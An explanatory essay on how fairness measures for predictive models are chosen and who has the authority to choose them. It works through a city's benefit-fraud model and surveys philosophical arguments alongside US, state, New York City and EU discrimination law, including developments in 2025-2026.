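| How many honest people does each threshold flag in each group? | How much is it worth to spare one of them? |
| Why do the base rates differ? | Should the city make up for differences that people did not cause? |
| How long does an investigation take, and how stressful is it? | How much may the city ask of an honest claimant? |
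| How small a gap could a better model achieve? | How large a gap is acceptable? |
| Which measure do residents prefer? | How much weight should their preferences have? |

The first column also involves value judgments, because every count depends on a definition. If the city decided that overpayments below €100 don't warrant investigation, some flags now counted as correct would be counted as wrong, even though the claims hadn't changed. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), even the way people describe their aims can affect which measure they end up with.

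Giving each column to a different set of people is also risky. Fazelpour criticises a common arrangement in which technical staff work out the best available trade-offs and someone else picks one according to their values. By then the staff have fixed the target, the data and the role of caseworkers, so officials may be choosing carefully between poor options. The people with authority over the judgement need to see the options early enough to ask for different ones.

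### Why the choice is political

The argument that such a judgement needs a political decision has four premises:

1. Each fairness measure puts some values ahead of others.
2. Choosing a measure shifts burdens from some people to others.
3. Reasonable people disagree about who should bear those burdens.
4. Whoever imposes burdens on people who reasonably object needs the authority to do so.

The first premise follows because each measure depends on an assumption about what justifies unequal treatment. Someone persuaded by the coin argument would deny that fairness requires most of the measures, but would still need to make a value judgment to set the threshold. The counts support the second premise. Raising the threshold moves a burden from honest people in group A to taxpayers, while equalising false positive rates at 20 percent would put 120 more honest people in group B under investigation.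 The second premise doesn't cover every improvement, since hardly anyone would object if better data reduced wrong flags in both groups without missing more fraud.

To support the third premise, philosophers often rely on what John Rawls called the "burdens of judgement" in *Political Liberalism* (1993), the reasons why sincere, well-informed people can reach different conclusions. Evidence is complex, concepts such as fairness are vague in borderline cases, people's experience affects how they weigh the same considerations, and there may be strong moral reasons on both sides. A retired investigator and a woman who once had her benefits wrongly stopped could read the same audit and disagree about the threshold without either being ignorant or selfish.

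Surveys give some idea of how much people disagree. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) imagined a city that offers people free rides to court so that they don't miss a hearing and risk arrest. Rides cost more for Black residents, who live further from the courthouse on average. If the city used its budget to get as many extra people to court as possible, 730 would attend and about 30 percent of the rides would go to Black residents. If half the rides went to Black residents, 710 would attend.

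The researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans. Only 19 percent chose the policy that got the most people to court. The most common choice was to match the make-up of the population, and many people wanted to give Black residents more than a proportional share. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose fairness measures for the personal features they thought mattered, and only six used the same measure or combination throughout. Both studies are small, and survey answers aren't necessarily reasonable. But the results make it hard to argue that people would all choose the same measure if someone explained the options.

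The fourth premise justifies the step from "value-laden" to "political". A statistician who picks a fairness measure for a journal article makes a value-laden choice, but people who disagree with it don't have to follow it. When a city uses the same measure to decide whose bank statements to demand, claimants who object still have to comply. Even if the city has chosen the right measure, that alone does not justify imposing it, just as working out the fairest possible tax system does not entitle someone to collect taxes from his neighbours.

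A council doesn't have to vote on every threshold. It can delegate the choice to officials, within limits it sets, as it does with many decisions that burden people. The argument rules out a choice that nobody with authority has made or delegated, for example because a developer kept the software's default setting.

### Private firms

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) applies much of this argument to companies. In 2016 Amazon used data to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. The company said it had considered cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a chosen neighbourhood. Narayanan considers it unjust to minimise costs alone when this perpetuates past inequalities. He asks how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should have to remedy, and who gets to decide.

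The first three premises apply to both Amazon and the city, but the fourth applies less clearly to Amazon. Amazon doesn't force anyone to shop there, and a company's owners normally have some right to decide how to spend its money. This defence gets weaker as people lose alternatives. A job applicant can ignore one employer's strange screening tool, but not if most employers in the industry buy the same one.

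The argument therefore probably supports different conclusions for public bodies and private firms. In a public body, someone with political authority should take responsibility for the choice of measure. For a private firm, lawmakers and regulators can set limits and leave the firm to choose within them, with tighter limits where people cannot easily go elsewhere. When Narayanan says that the engineers who build a model lack the proper authority to set its goals, he too is referring to the public sector.

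### The case against treating fairness as a technical property

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, calls writing it "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He argues that a decade of research and advocacy on algorithmic fairness has done little to prevent harm from automated decisions, partly because people treated a political subject as a technical one.

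Narayanan thinks this "depoliticized lens" was attractive because arguments about redistribution in the United States are partisan and rarely make progress. Treating redistribution as a technical problem, or as the enforcement of existing discrimination law, seemed to avoid those arguments. But somebody still has to decide how strongly to intervene. In the city's case, a developer might write a rule that false positive rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. If the developer can change only the threshold for group A, this software setting commits the city to missing 50 more bad claims. Narayanan gives the real example of organ transplants, where doctors may want to save as many years of life as possible but also to consider who deserves priority. He says the move to algorithms has favoured saving years of life, with little public debate.

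Comparing groups also hides objections that don't depend on differences between them. If COMPAS had made equal errors for Black and white defendants, people could still have objected to jailing anyone for a crime they had not committed yet. In hiring, vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but a tool that scored people at random would pass many of these audits. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent auditors test whether its tool predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

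He thinks the main problem with automated accusations of welfare fraud has often been that people could not appeal against flawed data. An auditor who compared only error rates in the city's model would not find out whether claimants could appeal.

Narayanan concludes that democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, is the proper venue for deciding how much inequality is acceptable. He advises scholars to try to change public opinion, because the public will fiercely resist a measure it dislikes, however brilliant the philosophical defence. This is good strategic advice, but it doesn't show that the public's choice would be legitimate. A majority might be comfortable with investigating a minority more often, so democratic authority needs limits, some of which the law supplies. Narayanan also goes too far in saying that scholarship should not inform decisions directly.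 A council needs to see the counts to choose sensibly between two thresholds.

Narayanan's title refers to his further argument that asking whether an algorithm alone is fair is a category error. Such an error gives something a property that things of its kind can't have, as when someone asks how much a promise weighs. He argues that fairness belongs to the whole institution that makes decisions, including its officials, rules and appeals. He cites a study of Kentucky, where a risk score for defendants awaiting trial benefited white people more than Black people. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the score by releasing more people, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within each county, the two groups benefited about equally. An auditor who tested only the score would have missed the effect of the judges' different responses.

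Fazelpour makes a similar point with an invented example about accuracy. One model has an average error of 0.50, another has 0.55, and a human expert has 0.60. The less accurate model is the better partner for the expert because its mistakes fall in the cases where the expert is strongest. If each case goes to whichever of the two partners handles it better, the combined error is 0.45 for the expert and the less accurate model, compared with about 0.48 for the expert and the more accurate one.

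These examples show that an auditor can't learn how an institution treats people by testing only its model. Fairness measures are still useful, because the auditor can calculate false positive rates for the investigations that took place after caseworkers accepted or overruled the flags. Narayanan allows for this in the textbook, where he and his co-authors treated the measures as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, but not as constraints that a system must satisfy. The term "category error" is therefore slightly too dramatic, but the instruction to measure the whole process and not just the model is sound.

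### Finding values by comparing policies

Narayanan doubts that officials making these political decisions could rank their values before anyone builds a model, and draws on a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. Lindblom argued that administrators compare specific policies that offer slightly different combinations of values, and learn what they care about by choosing, rather than agreeing on values first and then looking for the policy that best achieves them. A general ranking would be little help, because whether someone prefers liberty to security depends on how much of one they must give up for the other.

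An auditor can turn this into a way of putting questions to the city council. Few councillors could say in the abstract how many bad claims they would miss to spare one honest person, but they could compare three thresholds for group A:

| Threshold for group A | Honest people flagged | Bad claims found | Extra bad claims missed per honest person spared, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
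| Present | 100 | 400 | – |
| Higher | 50 | 350 | 1 |
| Highest | 25 | 275 | 3 |

The highest threshold would reduce the false positive rate in group A to 5 percent, the same as in group B. A councillor who chooses the middle row shows that she would miss one bad claim to spare an honest person, but would not miss three. She might not have been able to say so before seeing the table, and she could reasonably choose differently if a flag led to a letter instead of a home visit.

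However, a model needs an explicit threshold, while a caseworker can leave values vague and adjust them from one claim to the next. Narayanan therefore wants organisations to set goals the public can understand, and to do so while they build and test a model. The method also gives influence to whoever draws up the options. If the table had left out the middle row, the same councillor would probably have kept the current threshold.

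### Can welfare analysis make the choice?

Some researchers would judge each policy by its effects on people's lives instead of by fairness measures. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that requiring a model to satisfy a standard fairness measure usually produces a policy worse than some alternative, however one weighs the competing aims.

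Their simplest example is screening for diabetes. A test takes the patient's time and money, but early treatment brings a large benefit. If the benefit is 50 times as large as the burden of the test, patients gain on average from a test when their risk is above 2 percent. The researchers use a recommended threshold of 1.5 percent, at which doctors would screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. To screen 75 percent of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 percent for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test that would probably have helped them, and some white Americans would take one that was not worth the trouble.

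A second example uses data modelled on the hospital records from the study of the extra-care programme, with places for about 1,000 patients. When the researchers required equal false negative rates, 747 of the patients enrolled went on to have high costs, and 113 were Black. Enrolling the patients most likely to have high costs did better on both counts, with figures of 758 and 205. High costs were more common among Black patients than among white patients, so the model missed a smaller share of the Black patients who had them. Equalising the rates therefore required a higher enrolment threshold for Black patients.

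This is a strong argument against imposing a measure without checking how it affects people. In the city's case, the argument would rule out equalising false positive rates at 20 percent.

Data can't settle which of the remaining options to adopt. Among women aged 25 to 34, the same hospital data gave the opposite result, and the fairness rules enrolled more Black patients than the policy that found the most high-cost patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call several of the possible compromises reasonable and admit it is difficult to determine which to adopt. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, likewise say there is no one "correct" choice for the court rides.

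Diabetes screening is an easier case because the patient who bears the burden of the test also gets the benefit, and doctors can screen as many people as they like. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier paper with the same main title, state that a well-chosen single threshold "maximizes a natural notion of social welfare for all groups", but they make exceptions where wider effects matter more. In a fraud investigation, the honest claimant bears the burden and taxpayers get the benefit, so no threshold is best for both.

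The city could settle the matter by choosing whatever produces the most total well-being, whoever gets it, but it would then be adopting utilitarianism, one of the theories of justice in dispute. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that people can also defend a fairness constraint as a moral rule, whatever its results. Even under utilitarianism, someone has to find out how much the outcomes matter to people. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) lists eliciting these preferences among the main practical difficulties of the approach.

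### Cost-benefit analysis and its critics

Cost-benefit analysis tries to make different effects comparable by converting them all to one scale, usually money. Whittlestone and colleagues accept it as part of the process but object to relying on it alone, partly because they think it ignores that values are vague and hard to quantify. They add that the numbers can hide controversial judgements, and that putting a price on something can change people's attitude to it.

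The city's figure of €800 per honest person spared illustrates the problem of hidden judgements. An analyst who valued claimants' time at a wage of €14 an hour would price ten hours at €140 and recommend the present threshold. Another might ask residents how much compensation they would want for ten hours under suspicion, get an average answer of €1,000 and recommend the higher threshold. Both reports would look equally objective. The first method also values people's time by what they could earn, which is questionable when they are claiming benefits because they have little or no work. Officials who get used to a price for wrongful investigations may also come to see them as an ordinary expense.

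A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that the city faces the trade-off whether or not it calculates it. If officials keep the present threshold, they are refusing to pay €800 to spare an honest person, even if they don't realize it. Putting a number on a harm can also protect people. Narayanan, who shares several of the objections, describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Most studies comparing algorithms with judges avoid the question of whether jailing people based on their risk is justified.

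If critics complain that totals ignore who gains and who loses, analysts can add the extra weights of the priority view, but choosing those weights is the same judgement in another form. The calculation is therefore most useful as evidence. An auditor can publish the €800 with its assumptions and show how different assumptions would change it.

### Can philosophy find the right measure?

Stefan Buijsman and Herman Veluwenkamp are more optimistic about justifying a choice by argument. In *Measuring the right thing*, they propose that an assessor first pick the interpretation of fairness that suits the setting, by asking what purpose the concept serves there. That interpretation might be consistent procedure in a court and equal access to treatment in health care. The assessor would then work out which measure best captures it.

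In lending, for example, simulations showed that requiring equal approval rates across groups can lead banks to give a disadvantaged group loans that it can't repay, and the defaults may harm its members more than the extra credit helps them. If fairness in lending is meant to protect people's finances, this counts strongly against equal approval rates.

The method can show that a measure doesn't fit its stated purpose, and an organisation that followed it would find it harder to choose a measure just because it passes. The first step is difficult because people who disagree about justice will also disagree about the purpose. One person may want fairness in fraud detection to protect the innocent, while another may want it to ensure that nobody gets away with cheating. Even if a philosopher could prove one of them right, the fourth premise would still apply, because the proof would not give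 the philosopher authority over claimants.

### The organisation as its own judge

Mökander and colleagues avoid choosing between theories by letting each organisation decide which principles its audit will use. In their words, an audit provides "a playbook" and not "an answer sheet". They consider this flexibility an advantage because it lets audits fit local law and industry norms. They also think it would be naive to wait for philosophers to resolve their disagreements before using any automated system.

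Letting an organization choose its own definition of fairness suits a private firm that acts within the law and whose customers have alternatives. It suits a public body less well, because the managers who choose the definition are often the people whose performance it will measure. For example, a fraud department with a target for recovered money has an obvious reason to prefer precision to a low false positive rate. An independent auditor can verify that the department meets its own definition, but that doesn't give the department any more authority to choose one.

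Mökander and colleagues partly recognise this. They say that ranking conflicting values remains a normative question that an audit can't answer, and they oppose shifting ultimate responsibility from the courts to private actors. Their model works for the city if "the organisation" means the elected council, or officials to whom the council has knowingly delegated the choice.

### What the auditor may decide

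An auditor has authority over the quality of the evidence, but not over the people the system affects.

| May decide | Must report | Must refer to others |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run, and how many cases they need | Every relevant measure, with the counts for each group | Which measure takes priority |
| Whether the records are reliable enough to support a result | What each available option would do to each group | How large a gap is acceptable |
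| Whether the organisation's factual claims are true | Which value choices the system already contains, who made them and on what authority | What an honest person should have to put up with |
| Whether the system meets a definition that someone with authority has chosen | Any mismatch between the stated purpose and the chosen measure | Whether to use prediction for this purpose at all |

The auditor may also reject an option that makes some people worse off and nobody better off, since this requires very little judgement about values. The auditor may recommend one of the remaining options if the report labels the recommendation as the auditor's opinion and keeps it separate from the findings. Otherwise, a busy council may mistake it for a finding.

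Who should receive a referred question depends on the organisation. In the city, the council should decide which measure takes priority and how large a gap is tolerable, and managers can set a threshold within those limits. In a company, the question goes to the board, and also to a regulator if the company has more power over people than the existing rules were designed for.

The wording of an audit's findings matters because others will reuse it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes teaching ethics to mathematics students, gives the example of a company telling a judge that it has "mathematically proven" its algorithm to be fair. Even a valid proof would mislead the judge, because it would cover only the company's definition of fairness. An auditor of the city's model could write that precision is 80 percent in both groups, that honest people in group A are four times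 as likely to be flagged as those in group B, and that the council has not decided which of these matters more.

Managers may press for a pass or fail when nobody has decided which standard of fairness the model must meet. The auditor should refuse to give one and should not borrow a benchmark from another country or industry to fill the gap. The auditor can instead report that the model has no agreed standard of fairness to meet, and that the managers are responsible for using it without one.

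## Checking what the law has already decided

The city council can't choose just any fairness measure, because legislators and courts have already made part of the choice. When a parliament bans unequal treatment by race, it settles a question on which people disagree, using authority that an auditor lacks. The auditor should check the law before presenting options to the council, since some may be illegal.

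What the law has already decided depends on the country, the type of decision and the groups involved. A law on hiring may not cover benefit investigations, and a law that protects people by race may not protect them by income or neighbourhood.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law has two main doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using, without adequate justification, a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others.

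Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required applicants for some jobs to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Court ruled against the company because the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

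A disparate-impact case now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

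An auditor would ask similar questions about any system: how large the gap is, whether the target fits the purpose, and whether a fairer model would work as well. The law adds rules about who must prove what. But Title VII doesn't define "business necessity", so courts and agencies have had to decide how good an employer's reason must be.

Outside employment, the law may offer less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a neutral law doesn't violate the Constitution simply because it affects one race more than another. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money, as many welfare offices do. But in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, arguing that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. An American city could therefore have a large gap between groups A and B without facing a federal disparate-impact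 claim.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests that included a rule of thumb. If one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies would generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact, which the guidelines call "adverse impact". The rule is a version of statistical parity that allows some difference between groups' rates. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on very few people.

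The rule was written for hiring, so it applies to the city's model only by analogy. People who are not flagged receive the favourable outcome, and they make up 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. The ratio of these rates is 50 / 80 = 0.625, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

| | Not flagged, group A | Not flagged, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 50% | 80% | 0.625 |
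| A model that made no mistakes | 50% | 80% | 0.625 |
| Higher threshold for group A | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Highest threshold for group A | 70% | 80% | 0.875 |

A perfect model would get the same ratio as the current one, because the rule depends on how many people the model flags, not on whether the flags are correct. Only the highest threshold for group A passes the rule, and it would miss 125 more bad claims than the current threshold.

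Like a tolerance in percentage points, the ratio can hide a large relative gap when the adverse decision is rare. If the city flagged 5 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B, the ratio would be 95 / 99 = 0.96, and the model would pass easily.

### Why correcting one violation can cause another

To pass the four-fifths rule in this way, the city would have to set separate thresholds for the two groups. If the groups are racial, that is disparate treatment. Title VII expressly forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. A city that set thresholds by race in its fraud investigations would have to convince a court that it had a compelling reason and no less discriminatory way to act on it.

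New Haven, Connecticut, faced a conflict between the two doctrines when white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

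A single threshold for everyone is legally safer. The city can still try to reduce the gap by predicting a better target, removing unreliable data or translating a confusing form. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, the city could translate the form to prevent mistakes, but not to improve its ratio.

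This is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case, where an employer can lose for refusing an alternative with a smaller racial impact. Identifying such an alternative requires comparing results by race. Since the legality of a change may depend on its motive, an auditor should ask the organisation to record why it made each change.

### The federal position in December 2026

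In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, as JURIST recounts in *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then stopped using disparate-impact theory in their own work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

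The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 goes further, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. On its reading of Title VII, a disparity matters only if it strongly suggests hidden intent. An employer would have to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. A worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative, which would be difficult for a rejected applicant who can't inspect the vendor's models.

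The main argument for this reading is that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so liability for effects pushes employers to hire by racial numbers. *Ricci* shows the pressure is real. But New Haven lost, so the existing law already punished employers who overreacted. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that New Haven felt the pressure even though it faced no proven liability. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of Title VII. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court thought Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not just employers' motives.

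The opinion did not change Title VII, and workers can still sue employers for disparate impact, as Zheliabovskii explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). Lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) treats it as binding on all federal agencies, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green says in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that it binds only the EEOC. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped testing its tools because of the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

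On 8 December 2026 the EEOC decided, by two votes to one, to withdraw the 1978 guidelines' standards for hiring tests, and the four-fifths rule with them, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the commission approved a final rule. An auditor who still uses 0.8 as a benchmark should therefore present it as a chosen convention.

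The commission also voted that day to end a rule, in place since 1966, that required large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that some companies had misused the data to favour certain groups (*Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The EEOC can still demand such data in an investigation, but only if an employer has kept it.

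### State rules

States can keep their own disparate-impact rules. California's rules have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since 1 October 2025. They don't name a fairness measure or require an audit, but if someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. An employer that finds a problem and ignores it could therefore be in a worse position than one that acts on it.

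Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected characteristics. A model can therefore be unlawful there even if it doesn't use group membership as an input.

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. A broader 2024 act set out a duty of reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas including jobs, loans and housing. In 2025 the legislature postponed that duty from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite, so an auditor needs to check the current text. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that criticised Colorado's act by name and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

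### New York City's bias audits

Unlike most of these laws, New York City's Local Law 144 specifies a calculation. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor test the tool within the past year. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the selection rate by that of the most selected category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The employer must publish these figures and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

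The law does not set a minimum ratio. If a tool selected 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, the employer would have to publish the ratio, 0.625, but could keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

The required figures don't measure detection rates, precision, false positive rates or calibration, and they leave out age and disability. Error rates are missing partly because rejected applicants have no true labels, but without error rates, a tool that scored people at random could do well.

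For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers were exempt or ignoring the law, because some may not use such tools and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

Enforcement hasn't resolved this uncertainty. The city agency responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, they found 17 possible cases, according to their December 2025 report.

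### How a hiring tool can pass and fail with the same data

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an audit result can depend on how the auditor groups the data. The study used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers treated the others as rejected, since employers were unlikely to consider them further.

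When the researchers pooled all the applications, the tool recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio was 0.90, so the tool passed the four-fifths rule. They then examined each position separately and counted a failure only if the gap was also statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Among positions with enough applicants to test, 10.6 percent had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 percent on Asian applicants. These positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants.

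Pooling can hide such gaps because they can cancel out. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall selection rates could still be equal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure each position separately, as the federal guidelines intended. New York's official guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers and doesn't address the difference between pooled and separate ratios. A vendor could therefore follow the guidance and publish a passing result like the one above.

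The study also suggests that testing a model before use isn't enough. pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, and outside researchers confirmed this for seven of them in an earlier study that the company funded. The gaps appeared anyway, perhaps because the people who applied differed from those in the test data.

The results address only the first step of a disparate-impact case, so they don't prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers didn't test whether the games predict job performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, overstates the findings when it describes the tools as increasing racial bias, because human recruiters didn't screen the same applicants for comparison. However, about 60 percent of applicants didn't report their race, which the researchers think made them undercount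 the affected positions.

The selection ratio also misses harm that accumulates across employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. However, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, rejections were about as scattered as they would be by chance.

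*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm must shut people out in this way. If every firm ranks the same people identically and hires the best one still available, people rejected by one firm move up the list at the next. The number of people without jobs may then be the same as if the firms used different algorithms. This is a good reply where firms hire from a ranking, but it is weaker for pymetrics, where an applicant below the cut-off stayed below it however many others had found jobs.

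### Why European courts resist a fixed measure

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under a directive on racial equality from 2000, which also covers social security, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage". The organisation can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, which is harder than showing that the rule is rational.

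In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that European courts applying these rules decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be to count and what evidence is enough. A developer can't turn these decisions into a formula, because they depend on details that courts consider only once someone complains.

In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women had met this requirement. The Court didn't think the gap looked large enough, but said that a smaller one might count if it persisted over a long period, so no single threshold captures its answer.

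In another case, the Court relied on more than numbers. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering, while elsewhere it put them where people could read them. In 2015 the Court found this offensive and stigmatising because it treated the whole district as potential thieves. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company could have prevented fraud in a less harmful way. A city that investigated group A much more often might face the same objection, even if it had good evidence for each flag.

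A case can also depend on which groups are compared. In 2017 the Court ruled that a Danish lender had not discriminated by ethnic origin when it demanded extra identification from a customer born in Bosnia, because country of birth alone doesn't determine ethnicity. An auditor who compared only residents born abroad with residents born locally might therefore find a disparity that this directive doesn't cover.

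Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest that organisations publish a standard statistic and let judges interpret it. The statistic compares a group's share of the people who received the adverse decision with its share of those who didn't. In the city's case, group A makes up 71 percent of the people flagged (500 of 700) but 38 percent of those not flagged (500 of 1,300). The auditor then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as having irregular wages. If the gap disappears, irregular wages may explain it, and a judge can consider whether that explanation is acceptable.

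The proposal gives courts better evidence, but someone still has to choose which respects are relevant. Another drawback is that an organisation can't be sure its model is legal until a court has ruled, although a fixed ratio would have missed most of what mattered in the Bulgarian case.

In a companion article, the same three researchers criticise measures that treat recorded outcomes as correct, including equalised odds. They call these measures "bias preserving", because a model can satisfy them while reproducing inequalities already in the records. They argue that EU law is meant to reduce such inequalities, so an organisation should have to justify relying on these measures. Their argument is strongest when the records are unreliable or reflect past injustice.

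### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does not choose a fairness measure either. It requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate steps against them. If other data would not be enough, developers may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose under strict safeguards. Public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

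High-risk systems include those used in hiring and those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. A model that selects claims for investigation probably belongs in the second category, but the city should get legal advice on this.

The Act's bans on certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. Bommasani and colleagues say the requirements for high-risk hiring systems apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. Equality law still applies in the meantime, so the delay doesn't make discrimination lawful.

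### When a lawful choice still needs defending

A change in the law can make a resolution easier, riskier or impossible without changing anyone's chance of being flagged. An American employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.75 once had reason to expect questions from the EEOC. It can now expect less federal attention, but it could still face a private lawsuit. Using separate thresholds by race to raise the ratio would be legally riskier than doing nothing. In the EU, an employer with the same tool would have to show that the disadvantage was necessary, and no particular ratio would guarantee success.

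An audit report should therefore give the date and jurisdiction of its legal advice, and list which options the law rules out, which it requires and which it leaves to the organisation. The auditor should recheck this list whenever the law changes, because an option that was illegal may now be legal, or the city may need a new justification for its current threshold.

The law usually sets a minimum and doesn't cover much of what claimants care about. The four-fifths rule doesn't take into account whether a flag was correct, and many laws don't prohibit discrimination based on poverty. If the city's model doesn't use race and nobody intended to discriminate, it may well be lawful under American federal law at its present threshold. An honest claimant in group A could accept that and still ask why the city chose a threshold that puts one in five honest claimants in her group under investigation.

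## What makes a resolution publicly defensible

A resolution is a decision on which fairness measure takes priority in a system, and how far. It is publicly defensible if the organisation publishes reasons for it that the people affected could recognise as relevant, and if those people can challenge it. For example, telling a claimant that her one-in-five risk of investigation is legal gives her little reason for it. Even if a resolution is defensible, she may still disagree with it, and it may turn out to be wrong.

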